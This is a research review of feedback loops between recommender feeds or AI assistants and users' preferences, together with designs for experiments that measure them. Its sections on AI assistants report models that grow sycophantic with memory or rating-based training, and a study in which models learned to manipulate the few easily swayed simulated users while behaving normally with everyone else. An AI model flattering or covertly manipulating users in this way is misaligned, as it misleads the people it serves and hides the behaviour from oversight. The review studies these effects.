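The null results do rule out some claims of large effects. If YouTube's recommendations radicalised typical viewers within a few sessions, the experiments of Liu and colleagues would very probably have detected it. On X, the figures for switching the algorithm on imply that seven weeks of exposure moved the average index of partisanship and polarisation by no more than about 0.04 standard deviations in either direction. The change would have been far bigger if the feed had turned large numbers of Democrats into Republicans over one summer.

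Small effects that accumulate are much harder to exclude. Suppose one session shifts someone's attitude by 0.01 on the index from 0 to 1, too little for the YouTube experiments to detect. If nothing fades, 30 sessions add up to 0.3. If a tenth of the accumulated shift fades between sessions, the total levels off at about 0.1, still several times the smallest effect the experiments could detect. If most of each shift is gone by the next day, the total stays very small. A single session can't show which of these is closest to the truth. On X, opinions on current issues shifted in seven weeks but partisanship did not, and the University of St.Gallen, where one of the authors works, suggests that deeper political identities may need much longer.

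The average effect can also be small when a few people are strongly affected. If 2% of users moved by a full standard deviation and everyone else did not move, the average would move by 0.02 standard deviations, which is within the margin of error of the experiment on X. On a platform with 400 million daily users, 2% is eight million people. Liu and colleagues looked for groups that responded more strongly, by age, education, political interest and use of YouTube, and found none, but they say their samples could not reveal a small and highly susceptible minority.

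A comparison between two feeds can also show no effect because the feeds deliver nearly the same exposure. This may have happened when participants switched off X's algorithm, since the share of conservative posts they saw hardly changed. Their steady opinions are therefore very weak evidence about *a*, because even if exposure has a large effect, such a small change in exposure would barely move opinions.

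Finally, all these experiments compare people who share a platform and a wider culture. If a recommender rewards angry posts, creators will write more of them, and these also reach users with a chronological feed. Friends also pass on what they have seen. Comparing the two groups misses any effect that reaches both equally. Spillover through the shared model also hides part of the effect, and Luo and colleagues conclude that their estimates probably understate the campaign's effect. An experiment that randomises individuals can measure what a feed does to one person while everyone else's feed stays the same. Measuring the algorithm's effect on a whole population would require randomising entire communities, or comparing places where a platform changed its algorithm at different times.

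## What experiments on AI assistants have found

Researchers can change what an AI assistant tells people just by editing its instructions, whereas changing what people see on X required paid volunteers or a browser extension. This makes the arrow from assistant to user fairly easy to test. The arrow from user to assistant is harder to test because the provider controls memory and retraining, so most experiments test one arrow at a time.

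### A single conversation

Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, asked 616 people in the UK to place themselves on a scale from 0 (feminism has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). Three groups then spoke aloud with GPT-4o (since retired) for about ten minutes. In two of these groups, the model had instructions to take one side of the issue, but not to persuade anyone. A control group recorded their own views instead. Everyone placed themselves on the scale again straight afterwards.

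| Instructions to the model | Change in opinion compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Hold that feminism has not gone far enough | −0.96 |
| Hold that feminism has gone too far | +0.38 |
| No assigned stance | −0.37 |

The model with no assigned stance comes closest to everyday use, and talking to it still moved people toward "not far enough". Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the model learned to favour that view in training. They acknowledge that good arguments for the other side may be scarcer, and that some participants may have given the answer they thought more respectable. A model that favours the same view with everybody shifts the average view, whereas personalisation can push people apart without changing the average.

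Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025), in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs*, showed 304 people single written answers that varied in detail and confidence. Detailed answers in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident answers also changed how strongly people held their beliefs, but made fewer people switch sides. A researcher who recorded only an assistant's topics and positions would therefore miss detail and confidence, which are also part of the exposure.

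Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, studied values instead of opinions on one issue. They asked 200 American adults to write advice on three real dilemmas, such as whether someone should take a better-paid job in another city when their partner likes the city they live in now. After each dilemma, participants filled in a questionnaire on how much weight they give personal interests, such as achievement, compared with social ones, such as caring for others. Before writing about the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help people think without recommending anything. The other 50 read a fixed, AI-written summary of the considerations.

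Compared with reading the summary, the conversations shifted priorities toward personal interests by 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, or 0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations. On the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group were between −0.06 and 0.08, too small to distinguish from zero. About a third of this narrowing came from the control group's scores rising, and the rest from the other groups' scores falling back.

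Participants did all of this in one sitting, so most of the change disappeared within minutes and does not count as a preference shift. But a study that stopped after the second questionnaire could easily have reported that chatbots change people's values.

### Models that argue for a moral theory

Some effects last longer. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) built two versions of GPT-4o, one that reasoned from fixed moral rules and one that reasoned from consequences. In their first experiment, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the versions before judging it again. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 once more without AI. The researchers used these judgements to calculate separate scores for rule-based and consequence-based thinking.

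| Gap between the two groups, in standard deviations | Straight after the discussions | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based thinking | 0.90 | 0.53 |
| Consequence-based thinking | 0.98 | 0.73 |

If the gaps kept shrinking at the same rates, they would halve about every 18 days for rule-based thinking and every 33 days for consequence-based thinking. Two measurements are a weak basis for estimating a rate, but someone who consulted such a model every few days would be influenced again long before the previous effect had faded.

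The experiment had no group that talked to a neutral model, but each version raised only the score for the theory it argued for, so discussing dilemmas in general is unlikely to explain the change. A more serious problem is that the final test repeated the 20 dilemmas participants had discussed. They may have remembered their conclusions about a runaway vehicle or a scarce drug without adopting any general principle. A second experiment by Lyu and colleagues is some evidence against this, since the shifts in moral thinking carried over to people's views on public policy.

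According to Rahman and colleagues, an experiment by Teng and co-authors found that five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change moral judgements still had an effect two weeks later, while neutral chats had none. The neutral chats were also about a different topic, so this result does not show that only deliberate persuasion has lasting effects. The amount of conversation varies widely between studies. Lyu and colleagues recorded about 49 exchanges per person, whereas the typical participant who talked to a model in the study of values sent about five messages. Months of ordinary advice about work and family might have a lasting effect even if five messages do not.

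### A month of daily chats

The longest of these trials, reported in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026), ran for 28 days. The researchers worked with OpenAI and asked people to talk with ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or topics of their own choice. Before and after the trial, 981 people said whether they would choose to talk to an AI about personal matters, and whether they would choose to talk to a human about them.

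| Topics | Would choose an AI, before and after | Would choose a human, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | 31.6%, 43.2% | 82.6%, 72.3% |
| Own choice | 24.9%, 34.4% | 80.5%, 75.1% |
| Non-personal | 20.2%, 19.0% | 83.1%, 81.6% |

Everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, so it cannot show what would have happened in a month without AI. But the non-personal group hardly changed, so a general drift in attitudes toward AI is unlikely to explain the change in the personal group. Adjusted for people's first answers, the odds of choosing an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group.

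The starting percentages are a bit worrying, though. Random assignment should make the groups similar, yet 31.6% of the personal group would already choose an AI, compared with 20.2% of the non-personal group. With about 330 people in each group, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in a hundred trials. Uneven dropout might explain it. The trial enrolled 2,539 people, and those who disliked confiding in a chatbot may have been more likely to quit if they were assigned to do it every day. Adjusting for people's first answers reduces this bias but may not remove it.

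It is also unclear whether people's preferences changed or they only learned more about the AI. In two shorter experiments, Shi and colleagues had people talk about an emotional experience for five minutes with either an AI or a human stranger. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked with the AI would choose an AI next time, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked with a stranger. People who had originally asked for a human came to rate the AI's support as highly as people who preferred the AI had expected to at the start. They may have always wanted a patient listener and learned that an AI could be one. Either way, they are likely to return to the AI and confide more in it.

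In the month-long trial, people whose assistant validated their feelings more often were also more likely to choose an AI at the end. As with a feed's log, this association doesn't establish that one caused the other. An assistant has more feelings to validate when a person confides in it, and people who confide in it may already like doing so.

People can become less fond of a chatbot over repeated conversations. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) describes earlier work by Croes and Antheunis, in which people chatted with an older bot seven times over three weeks. Participants grew less attracted to it and told it less about themselves. Chatbots have improved a great deal since then, but the novelty of a good one can also wear off, and a 28-day study may be too short to show this.

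### How a user changes the assistant

A user can affect an assistant's later answers most quickly within the same conversation, but also through stored memory or the training of the next version.

In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked models for their positions on moral dilemmas and safety questions, had them debate another model for ten rounds, and then asked again. GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. When the models had to choose an action instead of stating a view, both changed their choice in about 40% of cases. Reading long texts about politics had smaller effects, the largest being 27.2% for Grok 4. When GPT-5 did research on the web, it changed its stated position in only 1.7% of cases.

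These debates probably overstate how much a typical user influences a model. The researchers picked questions on which models often disagree, and the opponent was a model instructed to argue, not a person asking for help. In the spoken conversations about feminism, Frantzi and colleagues found in an exploratory analysis that the model's wording stayed closer to the start of the conversation than the user's did.

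A new conversation erases this kind of drift unless the assistant has a memory. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested how memory affects *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to flatter or agree with the user at the expense of accuracy or good judgement. For two weeks, 38 American students used a chatbot for their ordinary queries, about 90 each on average. The researchers then gave several models either a student's full conversation history or a short profile drawn from it, and asked for advice on ten personal conflicts in which Reddit users had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. An answer counted as sycophantic if it did not suggest that the person had done anything wrong.

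| Model | Sycophantic answers without context | Change with full history | Change with memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 points | +45 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 points | +33 points |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 points | +16 points |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | Not significant | Not significant |

The short profile had a larger effect than the full history in the first three models. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) reports a similar result for three memory systems and five models, and finds that extracting notes from conversations substantially increases sycophancy. A provider might therefore be able to weaken this part of the loop by changing how the software writes its notes. The result for GPT 5.1 suggests that a model can remember users without becoming more agreeable.

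Part of the effect of a long history has nothing to do with the user. Jain and colleagues also gave the models conversations about facts and writing tasks that contained no information about any student. Sycophancy still rose by 9 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro, so most of that model's 12-point increase with a real history may come from the length of the text. Experiments on memory need this kind of placebo to distinguish responses to the user from changes that would happen with anybody's history.

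A different test comes closer to measuring *b*, the strength of selection. The researchers asked two of the models to explain policies on ten political topics, with and without a student's history. The history brought a model's explanations closer to the student's views, by roughly a quarter to half a point on a four-point scale, but only if the model had correctly inferred the student's politics.

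### Retraining on users' ratings

Feedback through retraining is slower than feedback through memory, but it affects everyone who uses the model. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days. OpenAI described the updated model as "noticeably more sycophantic", as quoted by Frantzi and colleagues. It validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and reinforced their negative emotions. OpenAI explained that it had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. It also thought changes involving memory and newer data might have contributed, so we cannot tell from this episode how much of the effect came from the ratings alone.

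Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model to give answers that people rate highly. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that this training increases sycophancy if flattering answers are overrepresented among the highly rated ones that the model already produces. Suppose 30% of a model's answers flatter the user and raters give them a reward one unit higher than the rest. A standard form of RLHF multiplies each answer's probability by exp(reward/β), where β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its original behaviour, and then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. The share of flattering answers rises from 30% to 54% with β = 1, and to 76% with β = 0.5.

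In 2024, Williams and co-authors trained language models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate users into giving good ratings. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were easy to manipulate, a model could learn to target them and behave well with everyone else. The GPT-4o update later showed that ratings from real users could help push a commercial model toward flattery, but it is not evidence of targeting. Targeting would be much harder to spot because the average conversation would look normal.

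Most sycophancy may not come from ratings. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) measured it at every saved stage of models whose developers had published the whole training process. Most of it appeared during pre-training, when a model learns to predict ordinary text, and during fine-tuning on example answers, before any training on human preferences. This shifts some of the responsibility from users' tastes to developers' choices. The result is consistent with the mathematics above, since multiplying the probability of a flattering answer has no effect if the model never gives one. It does not show what happens when a company adds live ratings from its own users, as OpenAI did.

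Retraining closes a loop through preferences only if flattery also changes what users want, and there is little evidence that it does. Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025), in *Technological folie à deux*, argue that training on ratings teaches models to flatter because raters enjoy validation. The results from the spoken conversations fit this account. Flattery was associated with a better mood and a stronger sense of agreement with the model, both of which are likely to earn a positive rating, but not with a larger change of opinion.

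That null result is weak evidence, because 87% to 98% of the conversations contained flattery, leaving few without it for comparison. The 95% interval for the effect on opinion runs from about −0.5 to 0.4 points, which includes an effect as large as that of talking to the model with no assigned stance. Flattery may also change people's attachment to the assistant more than it changes their politics, which would fit the results of the month-long trial better.

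### The lock-in hypothesis

In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) consider the whole feedback loop between a population and the AI model it shares. They propose that the model learns people's beliefs, repeats them with added authority, and then learns them again, until the population settles on false beliefs that new evidence can hardly change.

In the formal model, one assistant and N − 1 people all try to estimate the same unknown number, each taking repeated noisy measurements of it. In each round, the assistant combines its measurements with everybody's current estimate, giving each person's confidence a weight λ₁. Each person combines their own measurements with the assistant's estimate, giving its confidence a weight λ₂. People treat the assistant as an independent source, but its estimate already contains what they told it earlier. They therefore count their own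 evidence again, and the assistant uses their inflated confidence in its next estimate.

Qiu and colleagues prove that the group locks into a false estimate if:

(N − 1)·λ₁·λ₂ > 1

The left side is the loop gain for the assistant's confidence. With a gain of 0.9, recounting eventually makes the assistant 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10 times too confident, but new measurements still pull the estimate toward the truth. With a gain of 1.1, confidence from the loop grows exponentially while evidence from measurements accumulates at a steady rate, so chance errors in the first few rounds become permanent.

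For 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for lock-in, but this result depends heavily on how λ₁ changes with the size of the group. If the assistant averages its users' confidence instead of adding it up, λ₁ is 1/(N − 1) and the gain is λ₂. Lock-in then requires people to trust the assistant more than they trust themselves, whatever the size of the group. Qiu and colleagues recognise that trust in each member tends to shrink as a group grows. They also point out that fact-checking, and abilities that models acquire independently of people, work against lock-in.

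Tracking where reports come from could also weaken the loop. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) simulates a chain in which people repeat an AI's reports without adding any evidence. Training the AI models to give less weight to reports derived from earlier ones reduced the drift in their beliefs and two related errors by 65% to 91% on average.

Qiu and colleagues then simulated the loop in ordinary language. They had 100 copies of a small model, GPT-4.1 Nano, play people with views taken from a Reddit debating forum. Another copy played an expert who issued a summary of everyone's views, and the simulated people then revised their own. On all four topics, views that began spread across a spectrum ended up clustered near one end.

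The influence in this simulation comes from the instructions, which told the agents how far to trust the expert. All the participants were also copies of the same model, so a shared leaning could explain some of the convergence. Dohnány and colleagues' simulation of a per-user loop has a similar limit. They had GPT-4o-mini play both a chatbot and a user with some degree of paranoia in 300 short conversations, and each side's paranoia increased the other's. The result is much better evidence of how the chatbot responds to a paranoid user than of how a person would respond to the chatbot.

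### Evidence from a year of real chats

The lock-in study's only data from real users come from WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models through a website other than OpenAI's own. Qiu and colleagues extracted the concepts in people's messages and measured how varied they were, focusing on concepts related to morality, politics or religion.

The researchers expected variety to fall over time. It fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in conversations with GPT-3.5. They also expected the trend to turn downward whenever the website switched to a newer version of a model, because the developer would have trained that version on more recent human data. On their main measure, this happened at all three switches they could test. Among the most active 1% of users, all six measures of variety fell after switches, but only two of the falls were statistically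 significant.

A sudden bend in the trend on the day of a switch is some evidence that the new version caused it, because most other influences change gradually. But a new version can differ from the old one in many ways besides the beliefs it learned from users. For example, it may be better at some tasks and attract different questions. People's messages also reflect the topics they ask about, which can become narrower while their beliefs stay the same.

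A more basic objection is that a switch between versions can test only one arrow, from the model to its users. Even if the new version did narrow what people wrote, there is a feedback loop only if it did so because of what earlier users had written. Showing this would require comparing versions that differ only in whether their training included users' recent data. WildChat contains no such comparison, and its users may not have supplied any of the training data. Qiu and colleagues call their evidence early-stage, warn that other events at the time of a switch could distort the results, and say they are not certain why the drops occur.

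Selection and influence are also hard to tell apart in individual users. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of a person who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the person may have turned to it because they were isolated, or both. Li and colleagues therefore treat the feedback loop between assistant and user as a hypothesis to investigate.

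### Which links experiments support

| Link | Best evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| From a model with an assigned view to a user's judgement | Randomised experiments, with effects up to two weeks later | Experimental support |
| From ordinary conversation to a user's opinions and values | Randomised experiments, measured the same day | Experimental support for short effects; lasting effects are inferred |
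| From personal conversations to a wish to confide in AI | A 28-day trial, randomised by topic | Experimental support, with some doubt about dropout |
| From a conversation to the model's stated views | Debates between two models | Experimental support for models; inferred for human users |
| From stored memory to more agreeable answers | Tests with real users' profiles | Experimental support in some models, no significant effect in another |
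| From users' ratings to a more flattering model | OpenAI's account of one update, plus theory and simulations | A real case, but no experiment that isolates the ratings |
| The whole loop | Formal models, simulated users and the timing of version switches | Inferred |

Multiplying the effects in this table would not give a loop gain, because a gain requires both arrows for the same preference and the experiments measure different things. One measures values on a questionnaire, another the share of flattering answers, and a third whom people want to confide in.

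The wish to confide in AI is the most promising candidate so far for a feedback loop. The month-long trial estimates how personal conversations change that wish, but not how much more emotionally engaging an assistant becomes when a user confides in it more. The trial's transcripts show only a correlation between the two, so measuring that effect would take an experiment that varies what the assistant learns about the user.

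## Designing a study that captures the whole loop

To capture the whole loop, a study has to measure how exposure changes a preference and how the system responds to that change, in the same people. For a system that adapts to each person separately, the procedure is:

1. State the effect. "Does the feed change taste?" could refer to the open-loop effect, the closed-loop effect, or the effect of replacing the recommender's rule. The plan should name one, along with the alternative feed and the number of weeks.
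2. Choose the unit. In a per-user loop, the unit is a person. In a shared-model loop, it is the model together with all its users.
3. Randomise. Survey everyone first, then let chance decide who gets more exposure and whose system keeps learning from them.
4. Log what each person saw, the probability of showing it, the system's predictions and the person's response. Save dated copies of each profile or set of memory notes, and the date of every software update.
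5. Wait until the estimated effect stops changing from one survey to the next.
6. Reverse the treatment for some people and keep surveying them.
7. Report the exposure each group actually received, the effect at each survey, the spread of preferences as well as the average, and the number of people who dropped out.

### Crossing exposure with learning

The core design has four cells. In the running example, half of the participants get one extra unit of cooking videos. Within each half, the system either keeps learning from the user or is *frozen*, which here means that everyone in the cell gets the same fixed share of cooking videos whatever they watch. The rest of the feed can still adapt, so that people keep having a reason to open the app.

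| Average preference once the loop has settled | No extra exposure | One extra unit | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen system | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Learning system | 0 | 0.395 | 0.395 |

The frozen cells give the open-loop effect and the learning cells give the closed-loop effect. The difference of 0.095 is what the system adds by responding to the user. In a study of an AI assistant, a researcher could vary how strongly the model encourages career changes and turn its memory on or off.

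The researcher can also estimate the open-loop effect from the learning cells alone, using the push as an instrument (0.395/1.316 = 0.3). But that estimate relies on the two-equation model, which the frozen cells can check. If the frozen cells showed an effect of 0.15, the researcher would know that something in the model was wrong.

The number of people needed per cell is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (sum of the cells' variances) / effect²

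The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level, and the 0.84 to 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting an effect of the stated size. Their squared sum is about 7.85. Preference has a variance of 1 in the frozen cells, where only u differs between people, and 1.887 in the learning cells. This gives:

frozen cells: 7.85 × (1 + 1) / 0.3² ≈ 174

learning cells: 7.85 × (1.887 + 1.887) / 0.395² ≈ 190

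gap between them: 7.85 × (1 + 1 + 1.887 + 1.887) / 0.0947² ≈ 5,050

A study needs about 350 people to test whether exposure changes taste, but about 20,000 to also measure the system's contribution. The larger sample is needed because that contribution is estimated as the difference between two effects. The difference is much smaller than either effect, and its estimate contains the noise of four averages instead of two.

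The required sample size depends heavily on measurement. If answers to the first and last surveys have a correlation of 0.8, adjusting for the first answers cuts the requirement to 36% of its original size, or about 1,800 people per cell. Without that adjustment, survey noise with a variance of 1 raises the requirement to about 8,500 people per cell.

Two smaller comparisons can show whether the large study is worth running. With about 450 people in each learning cell, a researcher could detect that one added unit of exposure had grown to 1.316, though clicks could cause this without any change in taste. Comparing the spread of preferences takes fewer people. With exact measures and normally distributed tastes, about 80 people in a frozen cell and 80 in a learning cell would be enough to detect the difference between variances of 1 and 1.887. If exposure had no effect on taste, the two variances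 would be equal.

### How long to wait

All these figures assume that the loop has settled. Suppose 90% of a preference carries over from one week to the next, and current exposure and outside influences determine the rest. After seven weeks, the effect in the frozen cells reaches 1 − 0.9⁷ = 52% of its long-run size. The learning cells settle more slowly, with a weekly carry-over of 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.24 = 0.924, so their effect reaches only 42% of its long-run size in that time.

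| Weeks | Effect in frozen cells | Effect in learning cells | Gap | People per cell to detect the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.157 | 0.168 | 0.011 | 360,000 |
| 26 | 0.281 | 0.344 | 0.064 | 11,000 |
| 52 | 0.299 | 0.388 | 0.090 | 5,700 |
| Settled | 0.300 | 0.395 | 0.095 | 5,050 |

The last column uses the settled variances, so the early figures are slightly too low. The gap appears slowly because the feed can respond to a change in taste only after it has happened. A seven-week study with 5,000 people per cell would almost certainly find no gap, and researchers might wrongly conclude that the system's learning makes no difference.

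Companies rarely wait this long. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop of 26 specialists from 15 platforms and four universities, cites a survey of 13 organisations in which most experiments ran for two weeks or less. But on social media, the effect of a ranking change on daily use can take about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, a two-week test would show about 28% of it.

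Occasionally an effect even changes direction over time. When Facebook removed some quality checks from feed ranking for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. The workshop's participants considered such reversals rare. In a Netflix analysis of 200 tests, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time. That is reassuring for a company choosing between two designs, but a study of preference change also needs to measure the size of the effect, and two months may still be too short for that.

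Engineers keep changing the product during long studies. Sigerson and colleagues note that many long experiments end up evaluating a sequence of treatments instead of a fixed one. If the software can't stay the same for a year, every update should reach all four cells on the same day.

### Switching on, switching off and following up

In the experiment on X, switching the algorithm on and switching it off had different effects, but users had chosen their own starting feeds, so the two groups may already have differed. A study can avoid this ambiguity by randomising twice. It randomly assigns people to extra exposure (on) or none (off) for the first phase, then randomly reassigns them for the second. This produces four histories: off–off, off–on, on–off and on–on. Comparing on–off with off–off shows how much of the first phase's effect remains, and differences in personality can't explain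 the result because people were assigned to both groups at random.

One follow-up survey is not enough to tell a permanent change in preference from one that fades slowly. With 90% weekly carry-over and a frozen feed, 26 weeks of extra exposure raise preference by 0.281. Seven weeks after the exposure ends, 0.134 remains, which might look like a lasting change. After 14 weeks, only 0.064 remains. A second follow-up that still showed 0.134 would suggest path dependence.

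Researchers at Google faced a related problem when they studied whether people learn to ignore search ads. A group that sees more ads will click differently partly because the page is different. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) isolated the effect of learning by adding a *post-period*. After about three months of different treatments, both groups receive the same treatment, so any remaining difference must come from the earlier months.

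The researchers also found a way to track the change as it happens. Each day, they give the new treatment to a fresh random set of users who normally get the old one. These users and the long-term treatment group see the same system that day, so differences in their behaviour reflect their different histories. Across ten system changes, people's willingness to click on ads approached a new level along a roughly exponential curve, as it would in a loop that settles. *Focus on the Long-Term* attributes these changes to the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked. Users may have learned what to expect from ads, which would change their information but not necessarily their preferences.

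For a personalised feed, the post-period should also reset what the system has learned about each user. When the bonus for celebrity clips ended in the experiment of Luo and colleagues, both groups had the same algorithm again, but the system had learned different things about them and kept showing them different videos. For a random half of each group, the platform could restore the profile it had saved before the study and stop updating it until the final survey. If treated users with restored profiles still chose more cooking videos from a standard menu than control users with restored profiles, the difference would lie in the users themselves. Comparing treated users with restored and unrestored profiles would then show how much the system's memory was adding. For an assistant, the equivalent is to delete the notes it wrote during the study.

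### When both groups train one model

The four-cell design works for per-user loops. In a shared-model loop, it can miss the feedback entirely, however many users take part.

The simple recommender from performative prediction shows why. It gives everyone the same feed, based on their predicted average taste. Without extra exposure, average taste settles at 1.316. Giving everyone one extra unit of exposure (a full launch) would raise it to 1.711, an effect of 0.395.

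Now suppose the company tests the extra unit on a random half of its users while retraining the model on everyone. The treated users' tastes rise, which raises the prediction, so the model shows more cooking videos to both groups. Average taste settles at 1.663 in the treatment group and 1.363 in the control group. The difference is 0.3, which leaves out the remaining 0.095 because the feedback reached both groups equally. A researcher who compared this result with the 0.3 from a frozen model would conclude that retraining adds nothing.

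Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the error from shared training data *symbiosis bias*. They found signs of it in an experiment that promoted recently published content on a large recommender in a random quarter of countries. Viewing of recent content also rose in control countries whose viewing overlapped heavily with that of treated countries. In treated countries, overlap made almost no difference. Brennan and colleagues caution that this before-and-after analysis is not rigorous proof, but we would expect this pattern if the shared model had learned from the treated countries' data which new videos were worth recommending.

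*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2023) gives an example in which the groups affect each other's models even though their ranking rules stay fixed. A platform scores videos by predicted completion rate and predicted watch time. The test version gives watch time more weight, so it recommends more long videos. These enter the pooled training data and change both predictions for everyone, including users still on the old rule.

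The bias can even make the worse system look better. Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove this for recommenders that learn by trial and error. A system that rarely tries anything new does badly on its own, but when the two systems share data during a test, it learns from the other's experiments without sacrificing its own performance to run them. They suggest gradually giving more traffic to the apparent winner. If overall performance then falls, the apparent winner is probably the worse system.

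In *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, Zheng and Zhao (2025) define the bias as the effect in a test minus the effect of full deployment. In the cooking example, the bias is −0.095. At the gaming platform Roblox, tests of a new thumbnail format found no significant effect, but performance rose after launch. Zheng and Zhao think creators may have redesigned their thumbnails once the new format was widespread. Other events could also explain the rise, so the case is only suggestive evidence of the bias.

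### Counting models instead of users

A company could give each group its own model, but two models provide only one comparison. Any two training runs differ by chance, for example in their random starting values or in which videos became popular early on. These differences affect all users of a model, so recruiting more users doesn't average the differences out.

Suppose such accidents make the average taste of a model's users vary with a standard deviation of 0.1. Detecting an effect of 0.1 on average taste would take:

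7.85 × (0.01 + 0.01) / 0.1² ≈ 16 models per group

That figure assumes unlimited users for each model, and the usual correction for small samples raises it slightly. With one model per group, the standard error of the difference would be 0.14, which is larger than the effect, and the researcher couldn't estimate that standard error from the data.

This is a serious obstacle for research on AI assistants, because providers release only a few major versions a year. A more realistic study might divide 16,000 people into 32 groups of 500 and give each group its own copy of a small model. Only half of the copies would train on their group's ratings. The result would apply to small models and small populations, but it would come from 32 independent loops.

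### Keeping the groups apart

Training each model only on its own group's data removes the contamination, but each model then learns from less data and performs worse. If one group is larger, its model also has an unfair advantage. Brennan and colleagues describe a remedy in which a company compares two groups of equal size and leaves everyone else out.

Si proposes keeping the pooled data and reweighting it. Suppose 30% of the treatment group's records and 10% of the control group's are about cooking, and the groups have equal numbers of records. A cooking record then has a 75% chance of coming from the treatment group, versus 50% for records overall, so it counts 1.5 times (0.75/0.5) when training the treatment model. Other records count 0.875 times. After weighting, cooking makes up 30% of the data, as in the treatment group.

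The basic form of this method assumes that both groups would respond in the same way to the same recommendation. We can't assume this in a study of preference change, because the treatment may have changed how people respond. Si says the method extends to such cases, but the weights must then also account for responses.

In *BAFF*, Oh, Youn and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of sharing data in a live advertising system. As the standard, they used a new model that served all traffic for two days and so trained only on its own data. Its cost per click was 19.6 in local currency, compared with 9.7 for a model trained on pooled data and 10.7 for one trained on its own half of the data. A third model, which also used the other group's records but only where the new model would have bid at least as much for the advertising slot, had a cost per click of 20.0. The test covered one advertiser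 for three days and the intervals are very wide, so the ranking could be due to chance. Still, splitting the data may not produce the same model as a full launch.

If creators also respond to the algorithm, a study may have to separate content as well as users. In *The Price of Isolation*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how this separation affects viewing at Snap, the company behind Snapchat. They gave two groups the same algorithm but drew one group's videos from 10% of creators and the other's from 70%. With the smaller pool, people spent 12.3% less time on new and little-known content and finished 19.0% fewer stories of that kind. When both groups have equally small pools, most of this loss cancels out of the comparison, but the result applies to a poorer feed than people normally use. Keeping the estimated loss of viewing time below 5% would require 47% of all viewers and creators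 for each group, leaving almost no room for another experiment.

Clusters are often the most natural choice for a shared loop. A platform could assign whole countries or language communities to different models, which would also keep most friends and creators in the same group. This makes estimates less precise, because there are few countries and they differ in many ways. The clusters are also not fully separate if people in different ones watch the same videos.

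A company can give the new model to different regions on different dates, in random order. Regions still waiting serve as the comparison, and everyone eventually gets the new model. This takes longer, and each region needs its own training data or the early regions will influence the rest.

Companies also use *switchback* experiments, which alternate the whole platform between two systems. These work poorly for studying preferences because the effect of one period carries over into the next. If a frozen feed alternated weekly between one extra unit of cooking and none, and 90% of taste carried over from week to week, average taste would differ by only 0.016 between the two kinds of week, compared with a long-run effect of 0.3.

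A study can also use the contamination to measure the shared loop. Suppose each region has its own model and is randomly assigned to give 10% or 50% of its users the extra exposure. In the cooking example, untreated users' average taste would rise by about 0.009 in the 10% regions and 0.047 in the 50% regions. Their own exposure rule is the same in every region, so the difference must come through the shared model, unless treated users affect them in some other way, such as conversation.

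### A simple test for whether predictions change outcomes

Before building a large study, a researcher may want to know whether the system's predictions affect outcomes at all. *Actions Have Consequences* proposes a test that needs no trained model. The researcher randomly assigns each case a prediction of 0 or 1, acts on it, and uses a chi-squared test to check whether outcomes differ between the two groups. For a feed, a prediction of 1 could mean treating someone as a cooking fan for a month, whatever their history.

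If a fraction α₀ of one group and α₁ of the other have the outcome, the paper estimates that each group needs this many people:

N = 3.84 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²]

Suppose 50% of people labelled 0 and 60% of those labelled 1 later choose a cooking video from a standard menu. The formula gives 190 people per group. With that number, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would detect the effect about half the time. For 80% power, each group needs about 390 people.

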